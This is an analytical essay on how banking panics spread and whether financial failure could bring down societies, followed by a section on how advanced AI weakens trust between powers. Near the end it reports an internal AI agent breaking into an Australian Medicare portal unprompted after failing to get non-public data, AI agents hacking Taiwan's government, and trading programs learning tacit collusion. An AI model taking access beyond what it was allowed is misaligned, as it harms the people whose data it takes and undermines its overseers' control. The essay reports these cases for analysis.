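Moessner and Allen (2010), in *Banking Crises and the International Monetary System in the Great Depression*, think a second loan to Austria might have stopped the crisis from spreading, although the country's finances may have been too weak for any loan to save them. Germany imposed exchange controls on 15 July 1931. On 21 September Britain left the gold standard, under which it had promised to exchange pounds for a fixed amount of gold. Bank deposits fell that year by 26 per cent in Germany and 7.5 per cent in Britain. The short-term international debts of the United States and European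 countries fell by 36 per cent in 1931, and by 54 per cent between the end of 1930 and the end of 1933.

Historians disagree about how the panic travelled from Vienna to Berlin. In *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, Eichengreen and DeLong point out that German banks had deposits in Vienna, and that investors began to suspect hidden losses in other countries' banks. But in the records Gil Aguado examined, Germans held only a negligible part of Creditanstalt's foreign debt. Fear, or Germany's own budget and banking troubles, probably mattered more than direct losses in Austria.

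### Kindleberger and his critics

The Great Depression had begun two years before Creditanstalt failed. Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Depression was so deep and long because no country would stabilise the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong quote his list of what a leading country needed to do: keep its market open to goods that sellers were desperate to unload, make long-term loans abroad when others stopped, and lend to banks during a panic. The United States had the means to lend. At the end of 1930 it held $4.2 billion of gold, 38 per cent of the world's reserves, yet it provided only $356 million in official international loans during 1931.

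Many economic historians disagree. In *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, Eichengreen (1996) describes and shares their view that the trouble came from poor cooperation and from imbalances peculiar to those years, not from the lack of a single leader. He does defend Kindleberger's claim that markets can panic on very little new information.

Britain's experience before 1914 supports the critics. Even at the height of its financial power, Britain needed help from two rivals when the London bank Barings nearly failed in 1890. The Bank of England borrowed gold from the Bank of France and sold British government bonds in Russia.

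This dispute matters for a bargain between the United States and China. An agreement between them might be enough if finance depends on cooperation, but if it depends on one dominant power, two powers of similar strength are dangerous even when they get along.

A third explanation is the gold standard, which required central banks to hold gold against the money they issued. Many therefore could not lend freely at home, let alone abroad. France and the United States had gold to spare. Using an estimate by the economist Douglas Irwin, Moessner and Allen calculate that central banks could have provided about four times as much support in 1931 if those two countries had released their surplus. But they think some criticism of France is too harsh, because much of the money flowing into Paris could have left again at any time.

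Countries could also help themselves by leaving the gold standard. The historian Adam Tooze notes in New Left Review that those that left earliest, such as Britain and Japan, recovered fastest. This suggests that the rules of the monetary system did at least as much harm as bad relations between governments.

### 2008: a severe crisis among cooperating powers

The 2008 financial crisis began with losses on American mortgages and had nothing to do with rivalry between states. It became a global panic after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September.

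*The international propagation of the financial crisis of 2008* (Allen and Moessner, 2011) explains why the failure forced other firms to sell so much. Many of them borrowed against securities they owned, and lenders wanted securities worth more than the loan. If lenders ask for $1.10 of securities for every dollar they lend, a firm with $1 billion of its own can borrow $10 billion and own $11 billion of securities. If lenders start asking for $1.20, the firm can borrow only $5 billion and own $6 billion, so it has to sell the other $5 billion. When many firms sell at once, prices fall, and the firms lose some of their own money and have to sell even more.

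In 2008 dollars flowed back to the United States, and foreign banks could not renew their short-term dollar borrowing. The Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks through swap lines, and these loans peaked at $583.1 billion on 17 December. From mid-October the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan could borrow without limit. The swap lines were the strongest rescue tool of the crisis, and the Federal Reserve eventually opened them to 14 central banks in allied and partner countries, including Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, but not to those of China or Russia.

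Rivals did cooperate in other ways. China and Russia belong to the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders met in Washington in November 2008 and in London the following April. In London they promised $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, mainly by tripling the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. China also announced 4 trillion yuan (about $586 billion) of domestic spending, which raised demand for other countries' goods. G20 members were less successful in keeping their promise to avoid new trade barriers. By March 2009 the World Bank had found that 17 of them had restricted trade, although nothing on the scale of the 1930s followed.

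Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, wrote in his memoir that Russian officials had suggested to China that the two countries sell large amounts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds together (quoted in UPI, 2010). The aim, he wrote, was to force the United States to bail out the two companies, which financed American mortgages. Paulson says he learned of this in Beijing in August 2008, the month Russia fought a war with Georgia, and that China declined.

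Reason's *From Russia With Love* reports that Russian officials deny the story. TheBlaze (2014) reported that when Paulson told it again some years later, he said he had heard it from a senior person he would not name. Without a second witness, the account is plausible but not established.

Trading figures do not settle the question. Steil and Walker report in *The Dangers of Debt* that Russia sold $170 billion of such bonds during 2008 and that China sold nearly $50 billion between June and the end of the year. Both countries could have had an ordinary reason to sell, because the companies that issued the bonds were close to failure until the US government took control of them in September. Central banks also withdrew at least $500 billion of deposits and other investments from commercial banks, mainly for fear of defaults.

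China's restraint had limits. When Paulson asked its leaders not to sell their American bonds, they replied that they would not sell, but would not buy either until others bought, according to an opinion article in The Japan Times (2015). A player in an assurance game would behave this way, although China also had its own large holdings to protect.

### How much the powers' relations mattered

| | 1914 | 1931 | 2008 |
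|---|---|---|---|
| Expected of rivals | Peace until 23 July, then war | Economic coercion, perhaps even invasion | Cooperation, with some American fear of foreign selling |
| First failure | Trade in bills of exchange | Creditanstalt | American mortgage securities |
| Main rescuers | The British state | The Austrian state, the BIS and the Bank of England | The Federal Reserve, other central banks and governments |
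| Recovery | Stock Exchange reopened after five months, but the bill market never fully recovered | US output regained its 1929 level around 1936 | US output regained its earlier peak by 2011 |

War damaged finance most directly in 1914, when it stopped sound merchants from paying their debts. In 1931 political mistrust delayed one loan and blocked another, but the bank it hurt was already insolvent. A loss of trust did not bring down a healthy financial system by itself in either year.

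The benefit of cooperation in 2008 is harder to measure. According to Moessner and Allen, central banks expanded their assets by 28.5 per cent in the year from August 2008, compared with 3.8 per cent in 1931. Short-term international debt fell by about 15 per cent from its peak, less than half the fall in 1931. But official help across borders was smaller relative to that debt, at about 2 per cent in 2008 against 7 per cent in 1931, although these figures are rough and may not count the same things. Most of the extra support in 2008 went to banks at home. Governments also insured deposits, and no gold standard limited what central banks could lend. Moessner and Allen still think the crisis would have been much worse if politics had prevented the swap lines, which is a reasonable judgement but cannot be tested.

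Three famous crises also can't show how often hostility leads to panic, because they leave out the tense years when finance kept working. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 without a banking collapse, though they had few financial ties to break.

The Agadir crisis of 1911, a dispute between France and Germany over Morocco, better shows how mistrust can affect finance without war. French lenders withdrew money from Berlin, German savers demanded gold and share prices fell sharply. But the big German banks survived, and the panic faded as the two governments moved towards a settlement. Hostility seems most dangerous to finance when rivals have lent each other a great deal, as France and Germany had then and China and the United States have now.

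## Would a financial failure bring down institutions and societies?

The panics of 1914, 1931 and 2008 did not stop people in the main financial centres from buying food. Governments and central banks got money moving again within weeks. A loss of trust between powers could end in societal breakdown only if payments stopped for long enough to halt the supply of goods. *Trade-Off*, a 2012 study by the physicist David Korowicz, describes how that might happen.

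### From closed banks to empty shops

In his study, Korowicz imagines a eurozone government, perhaps Spain's, defaulting on its debts and leaving the euro. In his overview of the study, *Trade Off* (Resilience, 2012), he predicts a food crisis within days and possibly irreversible damage within three weeks. Alice Friedemann's *Korowicz* reprints about half of the study, including the steps between the default and that damage.

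| Time since the default | What fails |
|---|---|
| One or two days | Savers run on banks in several countries, and cash machines and electronic payments stop |
| Several days | Shops, pharmacies and petrol stations sell out and cannot pay for new stock |
| About a week | Almost all businesses in the worst-hit countries close, and factories elsewhere start to run short of parts |
| About ten days | Governments may no longer be able to stop the financial panic |
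| About three weeks | The damage may be irreversible |

A financial failure disrupts domestic and foreign trade in different ways. The government has to close the country's banks for a week or more while it converts deposits into a new currency. Customers can spend only the cash they have, and shops that can't use their bank accounts can't pay their suppliers. Most shops keep small stocks because they expect frequent deliveries, so their shelves empty quickly. Foreign trade is vulnerable because it uses letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay exporters who present documents proving that the goods have been shipped. Exporters will not rely on a promise from a bank that may soon fail.

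Korowicz expects the damage to accelerate because a factory stops when it lacks even one essential part. Suppose a factory needs 100 parts and has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If every part has a second, equally reliable supplier, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Alternative suppliers therefore protect production very well against isolated failures, but they help much less if both suppliers use banks that have closed, which is the situation Korowicz considers.

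If factories stopped, the banks that lent to them would also lose money. *Estimating the impact of supply chain network contagion on financial stability* combined records of nearly all supply links between Hungarian companies with data on their bank loans. It found a few companies whose failure could spread and cost the country's banks up to 22 per cent of their equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses, assuming the banks recovered nothing from borrowers who defaulted. Complexity Science Hub's *Supply chain crises increase banks’ credit risks by 70%* describes a model in which contagion between banks adds 12 to 28 per cent to the risk that a single company poses to the financial system.

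Greece provided a partial test in 2015, when the government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Importers struggled to pay foreign suppliers, but shops stayed open, cards still worked inside the country, and the economy shrank only slightly that year. But Greece kept the euro, and the eurozone around it still functioned. Korowicz similarly argues that Argentina recovered from its default because the world economy around it was stable.

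His scenario of bank failures in several large economies at once remains untested. He also expected affordable oil to become scarce soon and help cause the crash, but world oil production kept rising for most of the following decade. He may still be right about how a crash would spread.

### How much bank trouble reduces trade

Korowicz says that over 90 per cent of international shipping relies on letters of credit. *International trade, risk and the role of banks* (Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr, 2017) gives a much lower figure, finding that letters of credit and documentary collections together cover 15 per cent of world exports, worth $2.5 trillion. In a documentary collection, the importer has to pay before its bank hands over the ownership documents, but no bank guarantees the payment. The most common arrangement is an open account, in which the exporter ships the goods and trusts the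 importer to pay later. This needs no bank guarantee, though the importer still needs a working bank to send the money.

International trade also needs credit because it is slow. Amiti and Weinstein, in *Exports and Financial Shocks*, cite estimates of 21 days to get goods from the factory onto a ship, 20 days at sea for a typical shipment to the United States and 23 days to get them from the port to the buyer's warehouse. An exporter can borrow against a letter of credit to make the goods. After shipping them, it can sell the foreign bank's promise of payment to its own bank at a discount. If that bank has no money to lend, the exporter may have to turn down the order even though the buyer can pay.

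These delays would give importing countries some time, since goods already on their way could keep arriving for weeks after banks stopped issuing letters of credit. But the importer's bank often holds the title to the goods, so a cargo could be stuck in port if that bank had closed.

Amiti and Weinstein measured the effect of bank trouble on exports by matching listed Japanese manufacturers, which accounted for about 80 per cent of the country's exports, with their main banks. They compared exporters with healthy banks to exporters with troubled ones in the same industry and year. A fall in foreign demand for an industry's products would affect both groups, so any remaining difference probably came from the banks. Because Japanese banks hid many losses in the 1990s, Amiti and Weinstein judged the banks' health by their stock-market value relative to the value in their accounts. When that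 ratio fell by 10 per cent, export growth at the bank's clients was about 0.8 percentage points lower the following year.

Two other findings support this explanation. Bank trouble had no significant effect in industries that shipped mainly by air, where exporters wait less time for payment. It also had less effect on companies with foreign affiliates, since a company's own affiliate is unlikely to default on what it buys from the company.

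In the crisis years of the 1990s, weak banks accounted for between 20 and 50 per cent of the shortfall in Japan's export growth. In 2008 and 2009, when export growth was 28 or 29 percentage points below its earlier rate, they accounted for about 20 per cent of the shortfall, or between five and six points. That was a serious loss but far from a halt in trade.

American data suggest similar effects. Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr (2015), in *No Guarantees, No Trade*, tracked US banks' trade finance in each foreign country over 15 years. If a bank cuts back in many countries while its competitors there do not, the cause is probably the bank and not its customers. To estimate the effect on exports to one country, they measured each bank's cuts in other countries and gave more weight to banks with a large share of that country's market. A typical cut (one standard deviation) lowered the growth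 of US exports to the country by 1.5 percentage points. The effect more than doubled in a crisis and was strongest in small, poor countries where few US banks operated.

Trade finance is also highly concentrated. Five banks held 92 per cent of US trade-finance claims in 2012, and a severe cut in trade finance by one large bank could reduce total US export growth by 1.4 percentage points.

Both studies measure what happens when some banks get into trouble and others keep lending, so the damage could be much greater if all banks stopped lending at once. But exporters find it hard to change banks even in normal times, so the estimates already include some of the harm from having no other lender. Crozet, Demir and Javorcik (2021), in *International Trade and Letters of Credit*, add that letters of credit helped some exports hold up during the Covid-19 pandemic, when trade was risky but banks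 could still guarantee payment. In a financial crisis, when the banks themselves are in trouble, relying on letters of credit becomes a disadvantage.

For Korowicz, the strongest warning came in 2008, when the Baltic Dry Index fell by 93 per cent after Lehman Brothers failed. The index tracks the price of hiring ships for bulk goods such as grain and coal, and is a poor guide to how much they carry. Owners can't quickly reduce the number of ships, so even a moderate fall in demand can make the price collapse. World trade volume fell by only about 12 per cent in 2009.

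### What people used instead of banks and money

An industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks from 1 May to 17 November 1970. About two-thirds of the country's money was in current accounts at those banks, and the rest was notes and coins. People kept writing cheques, although nobody could cash them until the banks reopened, and many recipients used them to pay someone else. By November the Irish had written cheques worth about £5 billion.

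The economist Antoin Murphy, who studied the closure, gave much of the credit to Ireland's roughly 12,000 shops and 11,000 pubs, whose owners knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. The economy still grew that year, though more slowly than the year before, and the banks needed months to clear the backlog.

It helped that Irish depositors had no reason to think the banks were insolvent, that some smaller banks stayed open, and that British money circulated freely. In a modern city, fewer shopkeepers know their customers and hardly anyone carries a chequebook. Still, the Irish case is good evidence that bank closures need not stop ordinary trade within days. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if people believed their deposits were gone.

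Many Russian companies in the 1990s could not pay in money or rely on courts to enforce debts. Barter rose from around 5 per cent of industrial sales in 1992 to about half in 1998. A power station might supply a steelworks in return for steel, then trade the steel for coal. Companies also paid each other with promissory notes, and local governments accepted goods as taxes.

Barter helped keep factories, electricity and heating running, but companies had to find chains of partners who wanted each other's products. They often overvalued the goods they exchanged, which hid losses and kept failing factories open. Russian output fell by about 40 per cent between 1991 and 1998, and male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Most of that damage came from the disorderly end of central planning, of which barter was one symptom. After the rouble's devaluation in 1998, companies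 earned more cash and barter declined.

Argentina tried to stop a bank run in December 2001 by limiting cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Protests and looting followed, more than 30 people died, and the president resigned. The government then defaulted on its debts and ended the peso's one-to-one link with the dollar. Provinces that had run out of money paid salaries and pensions in scrip, IOUs that people could use like banknotes. More than a dozen such currencies circulated at one point, according to the Taipei Times (2012). People accepted scrip partly because they could use it to pay provincial taxes.

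Perhaps two million Argentines also took part in barter clubs in 2002, using credits the clubs printed themselves. Many clubs failed within a year because organisers printed too many credits and criminals forged them. The economy shrank by 11 per cent in 2002, and more than half the population fell below the poverty line. Growth returned in 2003, when the national government began replacing the scrip with pesos.

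In Ireland, Argentina and Russia, people fell back on goods, or on promises they could judge or enforce locally. This worked much better for groceries than for imports, because a Dublin publican could vouch for a regular customer to local shopkeepers but not to a stranger overseas. Local trust was also easy to exhaust, as members of Argentina's barter clubs found. None of the three countries suffered a lasting societal breakdown. Russia came closest, because its courts and police had also lost much of their authority.

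### Two theories of collapse

In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Joseph Tainter (2006) defines collapse as the rapid loss of an established level of social, political or economic complexity. Societies solve problems by adding specialists, rules and layers of administration, all of which take labour or money. They usually try the least demanding solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same labour or money. For example, American dairy farmers increased the annual yield per cow by 50 per cent between 1850 and 1910 through better feeding, better sanitation and winter milking, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent. A society with falling returns on most of its efforts becomes vulnerable to collapse, though some societies have survived by becoming simpler.

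Trust has no direct role in Tainter's account of falling returns, but it fits easily. A letter of credit adds two banks and a stack of documents to a sale that trusting partners could complete without them. Similarly, rival powers that mistrust each other pay for duplicate supply chains, duplicate payment systems and larger armies. By Tainter's logic, these costs would weaken them over decades, much more slowly than in the process Korowicz describes.

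Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, puts more weight on inequality. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) defines a "Goliath" as a society of several hierarchies that people at the top maintain by force. In the theory he described on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), elites take more and more from other people and from the land, while corruption grows and rivals fight over a limited number of high positions. Power passes to a small group that is sheltered from the coming trouble and has little interest in change. Eventually a war, drought or disease brings down a state that might once have coped with it.

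Kemp began with a database of about 440 states and found that full societal collapse, in which political, economic and other power structures fall apart together, is fairly rare. He treats trust mainly as something that inequality damages, citing research that finds less trust in public institutions in more unequal societies. That correlation cannot show which causes the other. It also concerns trust in institutions rather than trust between states, so his theory gives little support to the claim that mistrust between governments destroys societies.

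Kemp thinks a collapse today would be far worse than earlier ones. In the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, he says people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. People then relied less on the state and could go back to farming or foraging. Most people now cannot do that, and states now have nuclear weapons. According to Peace Magazine's review *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20 and 50 per cent. This estimate is better read as his judgement than as a rate calculated from past cases. The reviewer, Stephen Riggins, doubts that ancient collapses are a good guide to the future and thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality.

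In both theories, a sudden shock does the most damage to a society that is already weak, so the same bank failure could cause a recession in one country and a disaster in another. Kemp also points to research showing that democratic states with more administrative capacity recover better from natural disasters. The same qualities would probably help in a financial crisis.

### How international institutions fail

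Unlike a bank, which can fail in an afternoon, an international institution can keep its offices and meetings long after its members have stopped obeying its rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had this problem since it lost its court of appeal, the Appellate Body. The United States began blocking appointments to the court in 2017, arguing that the court's members had exceeded their powers. Three of them are needed to hear an appeal, but by 11 December 2019 only one remained, and that member's term ended a year later.

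A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a court with no members, which prevents the ruling from becoming binding. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it the following month after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

Suppose an illegal tariff is worth 5 to a government, and WTO-authorised retaliation would cost it 8. The government should obey the rules if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 5/8. If that chance falls to 1/4 because the WTO's court has no judges, the expected cost falls to 2 and the tariff becomes worthwhile. Other governments may then expect more cheating and see less reason to obey.

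This loss of compliance can reinforce itself, but more slowly than a bank run, because the WTO has no limited pool of money that goes to whoever arrives first. Many governments also gain from keeping their own markets open. In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up their own substitute appeals system. World trade in goods rose from about $19 trillion in 2019 to about $24 trillion in 2024, partly because prices rose.

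This kind of decay is dangerous for finance because it may not matter until there is an emergency. The IMF could keep its staff and its money while hostile members refused to approve a large loan. Lenders might discover this only when a country needed help, much as Austria did in 1931.

### Measures that would stop the spread

Cash is the simplest backup for electronic payments. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. Shops can also accept cards offline by storing each payment and sending it to the bank later. As with an Irish cheque, somebody bears the loss if the customer can't pay, so banks usually set a low limit on these payments.

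Banks need a way to recover their records and settle payments if their main systems fail. Under an American scheme called Sheltered Harbor, banks store protected copies of customers' account data separately from their own networks, so that customers can still get their money after a cyberattack. Ukraine has a network called Power Banking, made up of more than 2,000 bank branches that use generators and backup communications to stay open during blackouts. They have kept basic banking services available through years of Russian attacks on the electricity grid.

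Stocks of essential goods give governments time to restore payments. Net oil importers in the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Switzerland requires companies to store several months' supply of staple foods. These reserves would last well beyond Korowicz's three weeks, provided the government could still get fuel and food to the people who need them.

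Governments can also use emergency powers to stop a run. Franklin Roosevelt suspended all banking transactions in the United States on 6 March 1933, and the closure lasted a week, according to Camera and Gioffré (2024). Banks then reopened once officials judged them sound, and within about two weeks people had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded. Argentina's restrictions went much worse. Its banks had promised dollars that the central bank could not print, and people had good reason to think they would lose their savings.

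To keep goods moving during such a closure, a government would have to treat trade payments differently from capital flight. Tax Research UK's *What happens if the proverbial hits the fan this time* (2016) proposes an emergency tax on capital leaving Britain, with an exemption for trade payments. It also proposes emergency credit for businesses whose customers have failed to pay them. Direct support for trade credit has a precedent in the $250 billion the G20 promised during the global financial crisis.

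Korowicz warns that preparing for a crash can cause one if the public takes the preparations as a sign of trouble. This is a good reason to set up offline payments and food reserves as permanent systems in quiet times. He also doubts that governments could rescue every bank in a worldwide crisis. Many governments could at least keep payments running in their own currency, even if inflation later reduced the value of people's savings.

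### When a financial failure would become a breakdown

A financial failure would probably become a societal breakdown only if payments stopped for longer than cash, local credit and stocks of goods could last. The failure would also have to be too widespread for healthy countries to help. Ireland did not need such help, and Argentina's trading partners provided it by continuing to buy its exports. Hostility between major powers would make a breakdown more likely, since each might refuse to lend to the other or to let its banks handle the other's payments.

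Even then, a state that could still pay its police and direct food and fuel to its cities could prevent the worst. It would be in much greater danger if its officials and soldiers stopped accepting its money or authority.

Electricity matters even more than banking. Korowicz points out that a power grid can run for some time without financial transactions, whereas a grid failure would quickly stop electronic payments. A war or a major cyberattack could disable both the grid and payments, and also block imports. Conflict between major powers is more likely to cause societal breakdown in this way than through a banking panic.

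## How does advanced AI weaken trust between powers?

Advanced AI could make conflict between the major powers more likely by giving their governments new reasons to doubt each other's intentions. It could also increase the harm from misplaced trust. The evidence comes mostly from trade restrictions, warnings by financial regulators and a run of cyber incidents in 2026. Much of it concerns this harm more than the loss of trust itself.

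### Products that contain AI

Friedman asks readers to imagine that the world's best artificial hip is Chinese and contains AI that studies its owner's body and adjusts itself. He would refuse one until the United States and China agreed on common rules for such devices. American officials objected to TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, because it collects data about its users and could influence them. Friedman argues that the same objection will apply to cars, watches and toasters once they contain AI. He joked to Chinese economists that by 2030 America might have only soybeans to sell to China, and China only soy sauce to sell to America.

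In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned Chinese software in internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. China had kept Teslas away from some military and government sites since 2021 because the cars carry cameras. These bans mostly follow from existing mistrust, so they are weak evidence that AI creates it. AI mainly increases the number of products that mistrust can affect.

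Friedman's joke is also an exaggeration. Soybeans made up less than a tenth of the $143 billion of goods that America sold to China in 2024, and buyers of natural gas or furniture don't have to worry about an algorithm. Companies can also work around distrust. ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture that other investors control. Foreign companies run Chinese AI models on their own computers, which keeps their data away from the developer, though the models could still have hidden behaviour.

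Mundie's remedy is a "trust adjudicator", a mechanism inside every AI system that would check each action before the system carried it out. It would check the action against the written laws of the country concerned or, where no law applied, against widely shared moral beliefs, such as honesty and respect for human life. Mundie thinks only AI could do this fast enough. He and colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to teach it simple moral reasoning, and he calls the small experiment promising.

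American and Chinese working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Countries that adopted the system would form a trading zone and could refuse to connect to anyone outside it. Friedman admits that this may be impossible.

Somebody has to build and update the adjudicator, and an American who suspects a Chinese-made artificial hip has just as much reason to suspect the adjudicator inside it. An adjudicator that could block any action in every car and pacemaker would also attract attackers, since a single flaw would expose all of those devices.

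The legal check has a similar problem. The United States and China both outlaw theft, but China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help its intelligence services, so handing over an American patient's data could be legal under Chinese law even if it is a crime in the United States. Friedman wants each device to obey the law of its host country. That would resolve the conflict in principle, but a Chinese manufacturer would still answer to the Chinese government.

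Britain tried something like an adjudicator with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, a centre paid for by Huawei and overseen by British intelligence officials examined the source code of the company's equipment. By 2018 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because inspectors couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. In 2020, after new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, Britain decided to remove the company from its 5G networks. A device that keeps learning from its owner would be even harder to inspect.

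Even allies have doubts about each other's AI. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the EU to depend less on the most advanced American models.

### What financial regulators fear

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Banks share software, cloud services and payment networks, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once, according to the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026). If several banks stopped making payments on the same day, customers might rush to withdraw money from others, and those banks might have to sell assets into a falling market.

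AI also makes cyberattacks cheaper. *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), estimates that a full attack on a computer network costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. The cheaper models fail more often, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each $100 attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts would cost $100,000 and have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

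Defenders, meanwhile, used to have weeks between the first exploitation of a flaw and widespread automated attacks. AI can cut this to hours, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Banks stay exposed while they test a patch, but they risk breaking their own systems if they install it immediately. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which monitors global finance for the G20, also warned in June that rushed patching could add to the problem.

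In August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He told firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several institutions (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He also said that G20 countries lacked systems for managing the deployment of advanced models (Reuters, 2026, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*).

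These regulators were warning of a danger and did not measure losses. The year before, the Financial Stability Board had said that authorities were still at an early stage in tracking AI risks in finance, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports that most attackers who use AI still rely on familiar methods. It cites an 89 per cent rise in attacks by such groups from 2024 to 2025, but finds that AI mainly added speed and volume.

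### Herding and faster runs

AI could also destabilise markets without any attack. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms using similar models might take similar positions and then sell at the same time. It also said that trading systems could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated a well-known experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The AI traders relied more on their own clues and less on the crowd than humans had. But when the economists steered them towards maximising profit, they herded in cases where following others was the profitable choice.

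Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a different kind of AI, trading programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs learned to avoid competing hard, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. This raised their profits and made prices less informative. Neither experiment included banks, governments or real money, so they provide little evidence about a crisis between states.

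Bank runs can be fast even without AI. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. If many people let AI assistants manage their money, a run could be faster still, because assistants built on the same model could all react to the same news within seconds. That reaction would supply the shared alarm that, in Diamond's account, starts a run. The assistants could also calm a run by taking into account that deposit insurance covers their owners' money.

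### What AI has broken so far

RSA is a method of encryption and digital signature that relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two prime factors. For six years, the longest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two engineers using AI coding agents raised the record to 862 bits and then to 896 bits in September 2026. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1024-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA systems.

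Banks and browsers mostly replaced 1024-bit keys more than ten years ago with keys of at least 2048 bits or with elliptic-curve methods. With the number field sieve, the best publicly known general factoring method, factoring a 1024-bit key is usually estimated to take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record, and a 2048-bit key about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit key. More chips and more efficient software won't close that gap, though a fundamentally better method could. For now the danger is mainly to old devices and to old messages that a rival recorded and kept.

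Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, caused more alarm. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

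The systems that settle payments between banks rarely use PHP, so a bank could lose its public website while its ledgers stayed intact. IMF staff note that closed, specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, but they expect this protection to erode quickly.

### Who attacked?

A cyberattack on a bank damages trust between governments only if one government blames another. In July 2026 attackers used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, could not tell which AI model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming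 a source.

A developer has a better chance of spotting misuse when it hosts the model itself, because attackers who download a model and run it on their own machines leave the developer no record of what they do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign, probably by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites this case and warns that agents with no human controller would be extremely hard to detect.

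Doubt about who attacked, and why, is most dangerous in a crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a scenario in which AI agents disrupt ports on America's West Coast for three to five days, just as military forces need to move through them. American leaders would have to decide whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one.

In one of the ESRB's scenarios, a hostile state secretly obtains a powerful model, and intelligence agencies wrongly expect the state to attack military and energy targets. Fearing exposure, the state brings forward an attack on payment systems. The ESRB attaches no probability to this scenario, but the state's reasoning resembles that of a government that races because it expects its position to get worse.

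States tolerate a lot of hacking when tensions are low. Taiwan counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, and Lee found that people in Taipei discussed such numbers without much alarm. An AI-run attack may therefore do little to change relations between governments that already expect to be spied on.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Some AI agents have broken into systems without being told to. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed autonomous hacks by August 2026. The best-documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

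Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
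|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
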